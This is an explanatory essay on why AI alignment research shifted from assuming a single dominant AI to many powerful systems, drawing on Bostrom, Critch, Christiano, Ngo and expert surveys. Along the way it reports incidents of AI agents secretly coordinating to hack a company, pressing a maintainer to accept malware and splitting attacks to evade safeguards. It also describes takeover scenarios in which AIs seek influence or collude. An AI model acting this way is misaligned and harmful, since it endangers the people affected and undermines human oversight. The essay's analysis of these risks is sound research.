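# Why alignment research came to assume many powerful AI systems: new people, new arguments or new money

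## The change from one AI system to many, and the explanations offered for it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people behind it want. The field's founders, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, expected machines far more capable than any human. They mostly wrote as if only one such machine would matter, because its goals would determine the future. From about 2016, a growing part of alignment research assumed instead that many companies, governments and individuals would build and run many powerful systems at once. The reason for this change is disputed. People with other assumptions may have joined the field, arguments and evidence may have changed the minds of those already in it, or funders may have paid for work that assumed many systems.

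In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten would all qualify. Early alignment writers were concerned with the last kind. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of their discussion, describes a friendly AI that might serve as a singleton and prevent unfriendly ones from arising. A singleton can contain plenty of variety. Bostrom compared it with a liberal democratic state, where independent agents pursue their own goals under one authority.

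Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known argument that centers on a single AI system. Tom Adamczewski, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed it in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found that the book combines a focus on alignment, the assumption of a discontinuity (a sudden jump in AI capability that puts one system far ahead of all others) and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump matters because it could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The jump also rules out learning by trial and error, since nobody could see weaker systems fail first.

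Eleven years after the book, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined a population of interacting AI agents. The report has more than forty authors and was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on helping AI systems, and people through them, to cooperate and avoid costly conflict. It sorts failures into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals still get in each other's way; conflict; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want. None of these requires one agent to become more powerful than the rest. Research has a many-system framing if it starts from several or many powerful systems, for whatever reason.

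A world with many AI agents can still have only one dominant power, though. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation described a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing a software maintainer to accept malware, and a hacking group that split an attack among sub-agents to get past safeguards. These incidents are good reasons to study groups of agents, but in each one the agents came from a single developer. A company could run a thousand copies of its model and still end up as a singleton.

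### A forecast, a research problem and a preference

Someone who "assumes many systems" may be predicting a world with many powerful AIs, choosing to study problems that arise only in such a world, or hoping for that world. The prediction, the choice of problems and the hope can each change independently.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a single authority over everything, partly because human societies had already grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives a technical reason to doubt that a single AI will gain that position. The first developer of a self-improving AI can leave its rivals behind only if the AI doubles its capability in much less time than the rivals need to catch up. Training a successor model now seems to take three to six months, so a developer with a six-month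 lead gets only one or two rounds of improvement before the next developer begins. The essay still leaves a good deal of room for faster routes, such as an AI that learns new skills without retraining.

Bostrom considered which outcome would be better separately from which was likelier. He noted that a singleton could stop arms races, prevent a scramble that burns up the resources of space, and steer civilisation away from evolutionary pressures that lead to dystopia. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas when one state among many goes bad, the others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example. He had already separated the two questions in a mailing-list message of late 1998, where he argued that several futures were possible, that human choices might decide among them, and that people should understand the options so that they could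 bring about the one they liked best. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also separates the questions and asks for more attention to both the likelihood and the desirability of multipolar futures, without insisting that they are likelier or better.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) states a preference for competition among AI providers, with hardly any forecast of whether it will last. It argues that rule by an AI or by a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone were rich, and so objects to safety measures that reduce competition or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. If anything, this worry makes sense only to someone who thinks competition might not last.

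A researcher's choice of problem doesn't necessarily reflect how many AI systems they expect. Someone who expects dozens of rival AIs can still spend a career on making one of them honest, since each will need it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses "single/single" for the case of one human and one AI system, and "multi/multi" for problems with many humans and many AI systems. He holds that solving the first may not solve the second.

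A remark by Wei Dai shows that inferring one of these from another can be a serious mistake. Dai, who had taken part in the discussion since its early days, was replying to Richard Ngo, a newer AI safety researcher, in the comments on Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). Dai recalled that the early focus on creating a singleton came partly from a belief that one project's AI would rapidly improve itself and pull ahead, but that people, Dai included, also thought competition among many powers might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes. Someone who thought this could see a crowded, competitive world as a real possibility, dread it, and therefore work on a single friendly AI that would end the competition.

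Dai was recalling a group's motives some years later, so the remark is weak evidence about how many people reasoned this way. It does fit what Bostrom wrote in 2005 about arms races and evolutionary pressure. If Dai is right, an early paper about one system is poor evidence that its author expected only one. The fear of competition has also persisted since the field moved away from the single-AI framing. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* reports that people have generally seen the many-AI world as even worse for alignment, because nobody can ensure that every AI in it is aligned, and because AIs that spend effort on human welfare may lose out to AIs that spend it all on expansion. This fear gives people who think a singleton is attainable a reason to build a good one, and it gives people who have given up on that a reason to study what happens among many AIs.

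### Was there a single-system paradigm to leave?

Some people deny that the field changed in this way. In a later post, Ngo made eight claims about how risk depends on interactions among several AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities). Ngo presented the claims as reasons to move beyond the standard single-AGI paradigm. A commenter replied that AI safety never had such a paradigm, that people had been talking about multipolar outcomes for a long time, and that people in AI governance had always cared about multiple systems.

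The commenter also argued that if alignment means making sure your own AI system doesn't work against you, then what other people's AIs do is a separate problem, though possibly a more important one. Engineered diseases might also be a more important problem, but nobody would call a move from AI to biosecurity a new paradigm within alignment.

Ngo answered that having many AIs changes the alignment problem. You might be confident that one AI is not working against you, but not that a thousand copies of it working together aren't. Or you might trust an AI in almost every situation, then realise that a rival who makes threats will deliberately pick the extreme one. Ngo added that one of the eight claims, that the first AGIs will arrive in a world already full of AIs nearly as good, had helped to draw researchers away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. The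 commenter agreed, but pointed out that these researchers had not moved to a multi-agent paradigm. Ngo accepted the correction and rewrote the line.

The commenter is plainly right that early writers had thought of many systems. Bostrom was weighing a singleton against the alternatives in 1998, and the Alignment Forum entry cites *Superintelligence* itself as discussing multipolar scenarios. The objection is less convincing about what technical researchers assumed in their daily work. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, written in January 2026, describes the classic alignment literature as almost always assuming that the first AGI ends up in complete control, and says that AI discourse at large moved away from this assumption "recently". That is one writer's impression, and it concerns a working assumption, which researchers can make in most of their work while knowing that other outcomes are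 possible. The change that needs explaining is therefore modest. People had discussed many systems all along, and more of the research came to start from them.

### What might have caused the shift

The most useful list of candidate explanations comes from the same 2019 exchange between Ngo and Dai. Ngo had been struck at a conference by how varied people's reasons for working on AI safety were, and had sorted them into six arguments. When pressed by Dai, Ngo named several shifts over the previous decade, but warned that these were a newcomer's impressions. Two of them are relevant to the number of systems. Fewer people based their arguments on an AI that improves itself, and more expected capability to rise gradually. People also gave more weight to Paul Christiano's scenario in which fairly ordinary AIs become the world's main economic actors and anyone who slows down to align theirs is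 at a competitive disadvantage. Other shifts, such as doubts that a rational agent must be a relentless maximiser, apply as much to one system as to many. Ngo's explanations were for all these shifts together, and may not fit each one equally well.

The first explanation was that no original proponent changed their mind. New people joined the field because of the old arguments, then disagreed with them and formed their own views. This is a composition effect, in which a community's average view changes because its membership does. It differs a little from the story in which machine-learning academics or social scientists bring their assumptions with them, since Ngo's newcomers form theirs after they arrive. The second explanation was that some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly. The third was that readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or that the proponents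 had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis changed.

Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these explanations were mainly responsible for all the shifts. Dai agreed that the changes were real and not entirely a matter of emphasis. Another commenter, Vaniver, thought they were mostly a matter of emphasis, because successes in narrow AI had made it believable that people could build a dangerous system component by component, without a self-improving AI to do the hard part. It is odd to call this a change in emphasis, since the explanation rests entirely on evidence about AI progress. The participants also had a stake in the answer, because Ngo held that new people and changed minds would each be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai replied that an important field would show some of both anyway.

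A different proposal came from a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Adamczewski had described how newer arguments dropped the assumption of a discontinuity, or set alignment aside and focused on misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values by competition. The commenter suggested that the boundaries of the group might have changed. Some people in 2010 surely already thought the main risk from AI was its use by bad people, the commenter argued, and perhaps they were neither new nor newly vocal, but "inside the fence more than before". This explanation, which can be called boundary change, is that different people's work came to count as alignment research, without new people arriving or anyone changing their mind. The commenter also warned against separating old concerns from new ones too neatly. Worry about arms races looks like a newer concern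 because it involves many parties, but racing appeals most to those who expect sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

Another possible explanation is money. Alignment research has depended heavily on a small number of funders, and a funder who likes a framing can pay for work that uses it without persuading anyone. The table lists what we should expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

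| Explanation | Who changes | When, and in what order |
|---|---|---|
| New people (composition effect) | Newcomers differ from established researchers, who keep their old views | The average moves fastest in years of heavy recruitment |
| Changed minds (conversion) | The same people give different answers at two dates | An argument or event comes first, then the change, soonest among those who met it early |
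| Changed emphasis | The same people keep their beliefs and write about other things | The "new" view already appears in their old work; topics move while stated beliefs hold still |
| Boundary change | Nobody; the field starts to count work it used to leave out | The many-system work is older than its authors' first appearance in alignment venues |
| Funding | Grantees and applicants more than people with secure posts | Money first, then hiring and papers; the topic shrinks when the money stops |

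Funding can only affect the field's assumptions through people, either by bringing in new researchers or by getting established ones to change topic. A finding that newcomers made the difference would therefore leave open whether a funder had brought them in. Arguments can also work in both ways, by changing an established researcher's mind or by convincing a graduate student to join the field.

Dates alone do not settle the question either, because an established researcher's arguments, a new laboratory and a new funder all appeared within a few years of one another. *What just happened?*, an insider's history of the field, describes a partial paradigm shift towards more practical and empirical alignment work around the time that OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, arrived. That timing is consistent with an explanation based on new institutions and new money, but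 the history gives the main intellectual credit to the public writings of Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013, before either organisation arrived. The shift it describes is also related to the change from one AI system to many, but not the same, since practical work on today's models can concern one system as easily as many.

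### Separating new people from changed minds

Part of the dispute is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose somebody surveys the field at two dates and asks whether respondents expect many powerful systems. Call those present at both dates stayers and those who joined in between entrants, and assume for now that no one leaves. Then:

change in the average = change among stayers + (entrants' share of the field at the later date × gap between entrants and stayers at the later date)

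The first term is conversion and the second is composition. The formula comes from economics. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) studied how much of a country's productivity growth came from existing firms and how much from new ones.

Two invented cases show why the average alone is useless for this purpose. In both, the field starts with 100 people, 20% of whom expect many systems. Another 300 people then join, so newcomers make up three quarters of the later field.

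In the first case, the share of stayers who hold the view rises from 20% to 50%, and 60% of entrants hold it. Entrants make up three quarters of the field, so the new average is 57.5%, a rise of 37.5 points. Conversion accounts for 30 of those points. Composition accounts for the other 7.5, which is three quarters of the 10-point gap between entrants and stayers.

In the second case, no stayer changes their mind. The view is still held by 20% of stayers, and 70% of entrants hold it, so the average is again 57.5%. Conversion contributes nothing to the rise. Composition contributes all 37.5 points, which is three quarters of the 50-point gap between stayers and entrants. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell whether the field's original members had been persuaded or outnumbered.

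The split in the first case depends on the choice of baseline. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with stayers at the same date. One older method compares them with the overall average at the earlier date, which here is 20%. That attributes three quarters of a 40-point gap, or 30 points, to entrants and only 7.5 to stayers, reversing the result. Another method uses the midpoint of the two overall averages and attributes about 16 points to entrants. Melitz and Polanec found that the bias in the older methods was as much as 10 percentage points of growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40% to 50%.

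They defend their baseline on the grounds that it gives each term a definite meaning. The stayers' term is the change that would have occurred had nobody entered or left, and the entrants' term is how much adding the entrants then changes the result. That is a sensible reading, but not the only one. In the first case, the average reaches 50% without the entrants, and it also reaches 50% with them if the stayers are held at 20%. Either process alone would have raised the average by 30 of the 37.5 points, so "30 points were conversion" correctly describes what conversion would have done alone, but it does not divide the credit between the two processes. In the second case, no stayer moved, so there is no overlap. The midpoint method still credits the stayers with 14 points, merely because their share of the field shrank, which is a good reason not to use it for this purpose.

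Departures can look like persuasion. Suppose that 25 of the original 100 people quit, none of whom expected many systems. The 20 people who do expect many systems now make up almost 27% of the remaining 75, up from 20%, though nobody changed their mind. Melitz and Polanec account for this with a third term, the leavers' earlier share of the field multiplied by the earlier gap between the stayers' and leavers' average views. To calculate it, a surveyor has to know who left and what they thought, which usually means following named individuals over time.

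Even with perfect records, the formula would leave some questions open. Boundary change appears as entry, because someone the surveyor newly includes looks the same in the data as someone who has just joined the field. Entrants may have held the many-system view for decades, or they may have adopted it a year earlier after reading a stayer's blog post, in which case the composition term includes a good deal of persuasion. The result also depends on what the surveyor counts. A researcher who takes up a new topic without changing any belief would appear to have changed their view if the surveyor counts paper topics, but would add nothing to the stayers' term if the surveyor counts forecasts.

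## First-hand accounts by researchers

The most direct evidence about changed minds is what researchers have written about their earlier views. The most detailed such account is Andrew Critch's essay *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), in which he tried to explain why he had found it so hard to interest LessWrong readers and their circle in multi/multi problems, those with many humans and many AI systems. These people belonged to the rationality community, which studies how to reason well, and the overlapping effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Critch found it much easier to convince AI researchers who cared about the moral side of their work but had no close ties to either community.

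More than one LessWrong reader told Critch privately that the community's lack of interest in multi/multi problems was evidence against their importance. They argued that if people who reason so carefully aren't interested, the problems probably don't matter, and that the academics who are interested may just be following institutional fashion. Critch suspected that the bias was on LessWrong's side and proposed several causes for it. He labelled each part of the essay as personal experience, public record or speculation, which makes his account easier to weigh than most.

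### A subject people chose to avoid

According to Critch, influential thinkers in the rationality community deliberately avoided discussing multi/multi problems for a time, and he sometimes did the same. They worried that talk about whose values a powerful AI would serve might lead companies and governments to compete over the answer, perhaps violently. They had some reason to think their discussions could have such influence, since Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accounted for a significant share of public discussion of advanced AI at the time.

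Critch supported this with a passage that Yudkowsky had written in a semi-private group and let him share. Yudkowsky recalled that people thinking about alignment had a vague sense of common purpose before Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, became involved. It was fragile, and he had to defend it every time someone asked "Friendly to who?" He held Musk partly responsible for destroying it, but said that somebody much weaker might have done the same, and that the chances of success may have been practically zero all along.

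Both men were looking back over several years, but an older document matches their accounts. A commenter on Critch's essay pointed to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a friendly AI should aim at. One of its stated requirements was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI was first set up. Yudkowsky wrote this more than a decade before OpenAI existed, so it can't be a product of hindsight.

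Other people remembered holding back too. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021), a LessWrong discussion of a tweet in which Yudkowsky condemned OpenAI's launch, the first person to answer admitted to having once opposed public debate. They had acted as if a benevolent conspiracy knew which conversations would help AI politics and which would harm it, but had since come to doubt that it existed. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years agreed that the debate should be public, but said such conversations had made them very anxious. A third participant still wanted to keep the subject off public forums, for fear of a culture war. These accounts make it more plausible that a habit of silence existed, though they concern whether to criticise a particular company, which is a narrower matter than whether to study many AIs.

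It is unclear how much cooperation there was to protect. One participant doubted that the prospects for cooperation would have been better without OpenAI. Another had long assumed an out-of-control race in which nobody knew who all the competitors were. A commenter on Critch's essay said that the importance of competition had been blindingly obvious in 1995 and that ignoring it was a serious mistake.

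If Critch is right, the silence is a second reason, besides the fear of competition that Wei Dai recalled, not to treat what early writers published as a guide to what they expected. It also means that some of the later change in what people wrote can be explained without anyone having changed their mind. Critch argued that keeping quiet achieved nothing once OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were openly competing. People could then write about a problem they had seen all along.

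### How Critch changed his own mind

Critch changed his mind as well as deciding to speak up. As a graduate student, from about 2010 to 2013, he tried to tell other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They often answered by asking who would decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. In his experience, these questions almost always drew the conversation away from the danger and hardly ever led to a way for the different parties to deal with it together, so he came to resist anyone who raised them. By 2015 he had started to think that the presence of many parties would affect the danger itself, even at a technical level. When he said so to others who worried about existential risk, they resisted him as he had once resisted others.

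Critch's story supports two of the explanations, new people and new arguments. A community that reacts badly to questions about who holds power will tend to lose the people who ask them, so its early consensus partly reflects who stayed. Outsiders who later arrived in large numbers could then have shifted the average view without persuading anybody. Critch, however, was an insider who changed his mind. He had shared the community's resistance before dropping it, and he states on his LessWrong profile that he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, one of the rationality community's own institutions.

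Critch's background makes him hard to class as either an insider or an academic, though. For his doctorate in mathematics, he applied algebraic geometry to machine-learning models, and he later worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The essay doesn't explain what changed his mind around 2015, so academic colleagues, a new argument or the news could each have done it. He later gave a reason for his view in an interview summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He argued that the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of competition among many AIs and stakeholders, in areas where companies have no commercial incentive to make things safe. This is a substantial argument, but it may not be what first led him to the view.

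### Politics, MIRI and problems without solutions

Critch acknowledged that his other causes are less well supported. One is an aversion to politics. He counted 32 well-rated LessWrong posts citing Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which warns that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. The essay doesn't tell anyone to stop thinking about politics, but Critch worried that readers who doubted their own judgement would stop anyway, get worse at it for lack of practice, and create a culture that appealed mainly to people who already disliked politics. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

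A second cause is MIRI's early choice of problem. Its 2015 research agenda dealt with one AI agent acting for one principal, the person or group it serves. Critch thought this was a sensible place to start, because mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial case. He speculated that MIRI's supporters then defended the framing too hard because they were really defending MIRI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. With critics like him, it was more urgent to establish that a powerful AI could have the wrong goals at all than to discuss how people who disagree should share control of it.

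The third cause is a habit of treating a problem as unreal until somebody can describe a solution. MIRI had faced this for years when it tried to interest people in alignment, and Critch thought cooperation between AIs was now in the same position. He hoped *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in 2020, would help by setting out well-defined questions. He also credited MIRI's circle with work that went against the trend, such as Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on how groups get stuck with bad outcomes.

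Several readers gave more ordinary reasons for working on a single AI. One thought that both problems had to be solved, but had something intelligent to say only about the single-AI problem. Another had specialised in aligning one system and left multi-agent questions to others, such as the governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A third thought that fewer people work on problems with many principals and many agents simply because they are harder. Their denials of bias don't count for much, since people with a bias usually deny it, but their reasons are specific and agree with Critch's own account of why MIRI began with the simplest case. Researchers like these could move to many-system problems once those became easier to work on, without changing what they expect to happen.

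One small search supports Critch. A commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures", a standard arms-control term for steps rivals take to reassure each other, and found five mentions. Two were the commenter's own, and two appeared only in bibliographies. That is very few for a forum so concerned with catastrophe, though its members may have discussed the idea in other words.

### Christiano's estimate and what it implies

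Paul Christiano, whose writings had done much to turn alignment research towards practical work, disputed Critch's picture in a comment on the essay. He argued that the rationality and effective altruism communities thought far more about bargaining and competition among AIs than typical AI researchers did. He looked at the proceedings of NeurIPS 2020, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and guessed that under 2% of the work concerned scenarios with many AIs. He guessed 10% to 20% for the two communities, and would have been surprised if any reasonable count gave less than 10%. His count included discussions of game theory among AIs, alignment schemes with several principals, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another about its AI.

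The estimate is rough. Christiano said the comparison was hard to make, and it compares a conference's papers with everything a community discusses, which can include forum threads. But the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal, and Critch accepted the comparison with mainstream machine learning.

It is a problem for the view that machine-learning academics changed the field just by joining it. In the invented field from the earlier arithmetic, 300 people join an original 100. If the original members keep putting 15% of their work into multi-AI problems, the middle of Christiano's range, and the newcomers put in 2%, like the average NeurIPS author, the field's share falls from 15% to just over 5%. To keep it at 15%, the original members would have to raise their share to 54%. Newcomers of this kind could raise the field's share only if it had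 been below 2% before they arrived.

The obvious reply is that the people who joined weren't average. To work out how unusual they would have to be, suppose that 2% of machine-learning researchers specialise in multi-AI problems and that nobody changes topic on joining. For more than 15% of recruits to be specialists, a specialist would have to be nearly nine times as likely to join as any other machine-learning researcher. Christiano's range of 10% to 20% would require a specialist to be between more than five and more than twelve times as likely to join. Since he put the NeurIPS share at under 2%, the true figures would be higher.

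Selection that strong is possible. People choose fields that can use what they know, and machine learning is so large that a tiny fraction of its researchers could fill a small field. For example, 2% of 10,000 researchers is 200 people. But specialists join in such numbers only if someone in the field wants them or a funder pays for them, so their arrival is partly the result of someone else's earlier decision.

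Critch's experience suggests a different kind of unusual recruit. The outsiders he found easy to convince were morally concerned AI researchers, and he doesn't say that they already worked on multi-AI problems. If people like these joined and then took up the subject, they would be newcomers persuaded by an argument. Christiano also thought these researchers differed from the alignment community, but in a way Critch hadn't stressed. In his experience, there was heavy social pressure outside the community to turn discussions of alignment into discussions of who should have power. People who arrive with that question already assume there are several parties, even if they have never written a paper on bargaining between AIs.

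The estimate also measures only what researchers study, not what they assume. An academic who publishes on image recognition may assume that dozens of companies will run powerful AIs, but that assumption wouldn't show up in conference proceedings. Christiano noticed the reverse in the alignment community, which did more multi-AI work than the mainstream even though its unusual technical views, most of which he disagreed with, implied an exceptionally unipolar world, one dominated by a single power. So average machine-learning researchers could have made the field more inclined to expect many systems but less inclined to study them. Christiano's figures are strong evidence against the claim that ordinary academics brought the research topic with them, but they don't show whether academics brought the expectation.

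### Studying conflict and taking part in it

Christiano's main objection was that Critch had conflated two activities. One is studying how conflict works and how it affects everyone's ability to get what they want. The other is working out how an action would shift the balance of power, and choosing actions on that basis. Christiano thought the alignment community did a lot of the first and traditionally avoided the second. He deliberately avoided the second himself, preferring work that benefits all sides, though he saw a case for both.

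Critch had already replied to an earlier version of this point, and he didn't think his claim depended on it. He distinguished between understanding how power works, deciding what it would be best to do, and doing it. He suggested that many people are afraid of being manipulated and see the last of these as manipulation. Their fear or disgust then spreads to the other two, so they avoid even thinking about power. He agreed that the community was better than the average machine-learning researcher at thinking about the future, but said it was worse than the skilled operators who really shift power and who will shape what happens. He also said he was surer that the weakness existed than of any explanation of how it arose.

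Christiano answered that nearly all of Critch's evidence was about doing politics rather than studying it. *Politics is the Mind-Killer* mostly discourages people from doing politics. Yudkowsky complained that Musk had acted to change which group would get power, but did not object to anyone studying how such fights go. Christiano allowed that people who dislike doing something may well dislike discussing it too, but said Critch hadn't shown that this had happened.

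Christiano's argument is stronger as a claim about the community in general, but Critch's account of himself contains the link that Christiano found missing. The graduate students had irritated Critch by asking who would be in charge, and he responded by resisting multi/multi questions in general, including technical ones that he later considered vital. This is one person's recollection from years later, and it doesn't show how common the reaction was.

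The idea that the community kept out of power struggles is also open to doubt. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo, then working at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its own power. Ngo added that this doesn't make its members selfish or hungry for power. The two descriptions are compatible, because a group can steadily gain influence while rarely discussing who ought to have it.

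### Later accounts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, changed his mind about a different part of the single-AI picture, the argument for a sudden jump in capability. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he reported that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling, and linked to a draft examining the classic arguments for a fast takeoff. He still gave high priority to AI safety and governance. Someone who gives up the argument for a sudden jump has less reason to expect a singleton, but hasn't necessarily come to expect many powerful systems.

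David Duvenaud, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, seems at first to fit the "new people" explanation, as an academic newcomer to the field. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he wrote with several others, argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI faithfully served whoever ran it, because competition would push companies and states to stop relying on humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives careers advice, Duvenaud said he started on this work partly by asking people at different AI labs how an aligned AI would end up running the country or the world. He expected the government to demand a version that never refused its orders.

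Duvenaud's question is close to "Friendly to who?", which Yudkowsky had spent years trying to discourage, and to the questions that had annoyed Critch as a student. By the time Duvenaud asked it, it could lead to a research programme. He doesn't seem to have brought the question from machine learning. He called himself an amateur in the social sciences that the subject needs, and hoped historians and economists would be provoked into doing better. He credited the part of the paper about culture to a co-author, Jan Kulveit.

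Duvenaud had worked at Anthropic on the standard problem of AI systems escaping human control, and he was still very worried about it. He thought the most likely future was some gradual loss of influence followed by a faster takeover, by misaligned AI or some other route. He leaned towards expecting competition to outlast any single power, because every past empire that tried to make its values permanent had failed, but he called this a very weak intuition. He also thought the only stable good outcomes would involve strong global coordination, a view quite close to that of the early writers who wanted a singleton because they feared competition.

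Yudkowsky later described no such shift. His view of competition was already bleak before OpenAI, and it became bleaker afterwards. According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein on a 2025 podcast that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity probably wouldn't survive. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, but both accounts are his own recollections of the same event, and people's stories tend to become neater as they repeat them.

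All of these people also had some stake in their accounts. Critch was promoting a line of research that his audience had been slow to take up, and it is more comfortable to think that an audience is biased than that one's case is weak. Christiano was defending the community he worked in, and said openly that he wanted to protect alignment as a separate project. Critch's admission that he too had kept silent, and had once dismissed the questions he now considered important, is more believable because it reflects badly on him.

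There are very few clear conversions, and they concern different questions. Critch changed his mind about whether many parties matter to the technical problem, Garfinkel about the argument for a single dominant AI, and the LessWrong participant about whether to discuss AI politics in public. The sample is also skewed, because people who change their minds often want to explain why to former allies, while a student who assumed from the first day that many companies would run powerful AIs has no reason to write an essay about it. Even if most of the change came from such students, first-hand accounts would consist largely of conversions.

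## Surveys of what researchers believe

Surveys can also reach researchers who have no reason to write about how their views developed. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Some worked independently, and the rest worked at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy.

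Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios, or "other", was to have been the cause. Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. A third is named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The organisers later thought this name was probably a mistake, because the book also describes many other scenarios.

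| Scenario | What happens | AI systems involved |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | One |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs learn by accident to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Several |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Many |
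| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been one without AI | Any number, but at least two human sides |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups deliberately use AI to do harm | Any number |

The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The averages were a little higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". An even split among six options would give each just under 17%, so the group as a whole looks almost indifferent, although individual respondents had stronger preferences. Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

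The median for the first three scenarios combined, in which misaligned AI takes control, was 50%. That is more than the sum of the three separate medians, because medians, unlike averages, can't be added together. Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers still worried a good deal about AI takeover but had many other worries too. On average, respondents gave the two scenarios with many AIs a combined 30% to 36% and the single AI 15% to 18%, so about two thirds of the takeover risk came from many AIs. Part of that difference probably arose because the list offered two ways for many AIs to take over and only one for a single AI.

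These answers assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't show how many powerful systems respondents expected. Someone could be 90% sure that many AIs will share power, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they do and 50% if one AI dominates. A single AI would then contribute 5 percentage points to their total risk, and many AIs would contribute 1.8. They would attribute almost three quarters of possible catastrophes to a single AI, even though they are confident that no single AI will dominate.

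### Estimates that fell

69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in AI safety or governance. This is the most direct evidence that people changed their minds, because it compares each person's estimate with their own earlier one. If the field had changed only because newcomers brought different views, hardly anyone would have reported a change. Nonresponse doesn't alter this conclusion, because even if none of the 60 people who failed to reply had lowered their estimate, about 38% of everyone invited would have.

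It is less clear what they changed their minds about. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents may have come to think another catastrophe would happen first, without finding a sudden jump in capability any less plausible. Suppose someone once gave a 5% chance to a catastrophe from a single AI and 5% to all other AI catastrophes. If they later raise the second figure to 15%, the single AI's share of the total falls from half to a quarter, even though they still give it a 5% chance. This could easily have happened, because almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Researchers who joined the field before then had few other scenarios to weigh against Bostrom's.

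Someone whose estimate fell because they found *What failure looks like* convincing now takes the danger from many AIs more seriously, which is the kind of change that matters here, but someone whose estimate fell because they grew more afraid of war may not have changed their view of the number of AIs at all. The published results don't show how many respondents fit each case or how far their estimates fell, so a drop from 12% to 10% counts the same as a drop from 80% to 10%.

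Respondents also relied on memory. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, which would hide some changes, though some researchers may instead exaggerate how naive they used to be. People who had left the field by 2020 were not invited. Some may have left because they stopped believing in the danger, and others may have left still believing in a single superintelligence.

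Newcomers can also have changed their minds, like the converts in Ngo's first explanation. Someone who joined in 2016 with a high estimate and had lowered it by 2018 would be among the 69%, but would count as a newcomer in a comparison of the field in 2014 and 2020. So the 69% shows that some people in the field changed their minds, but not that the original members did.

### Differences between professions

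Clarke and colleagues published no breakdown by discipline or year of entry. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a second-hand account of one from their full, unpublished paper. According to the post, people in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and people in tech were slightly more concerned about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. The graphs were hard to read, but the difference seemed to be roughly 10% against 15%.

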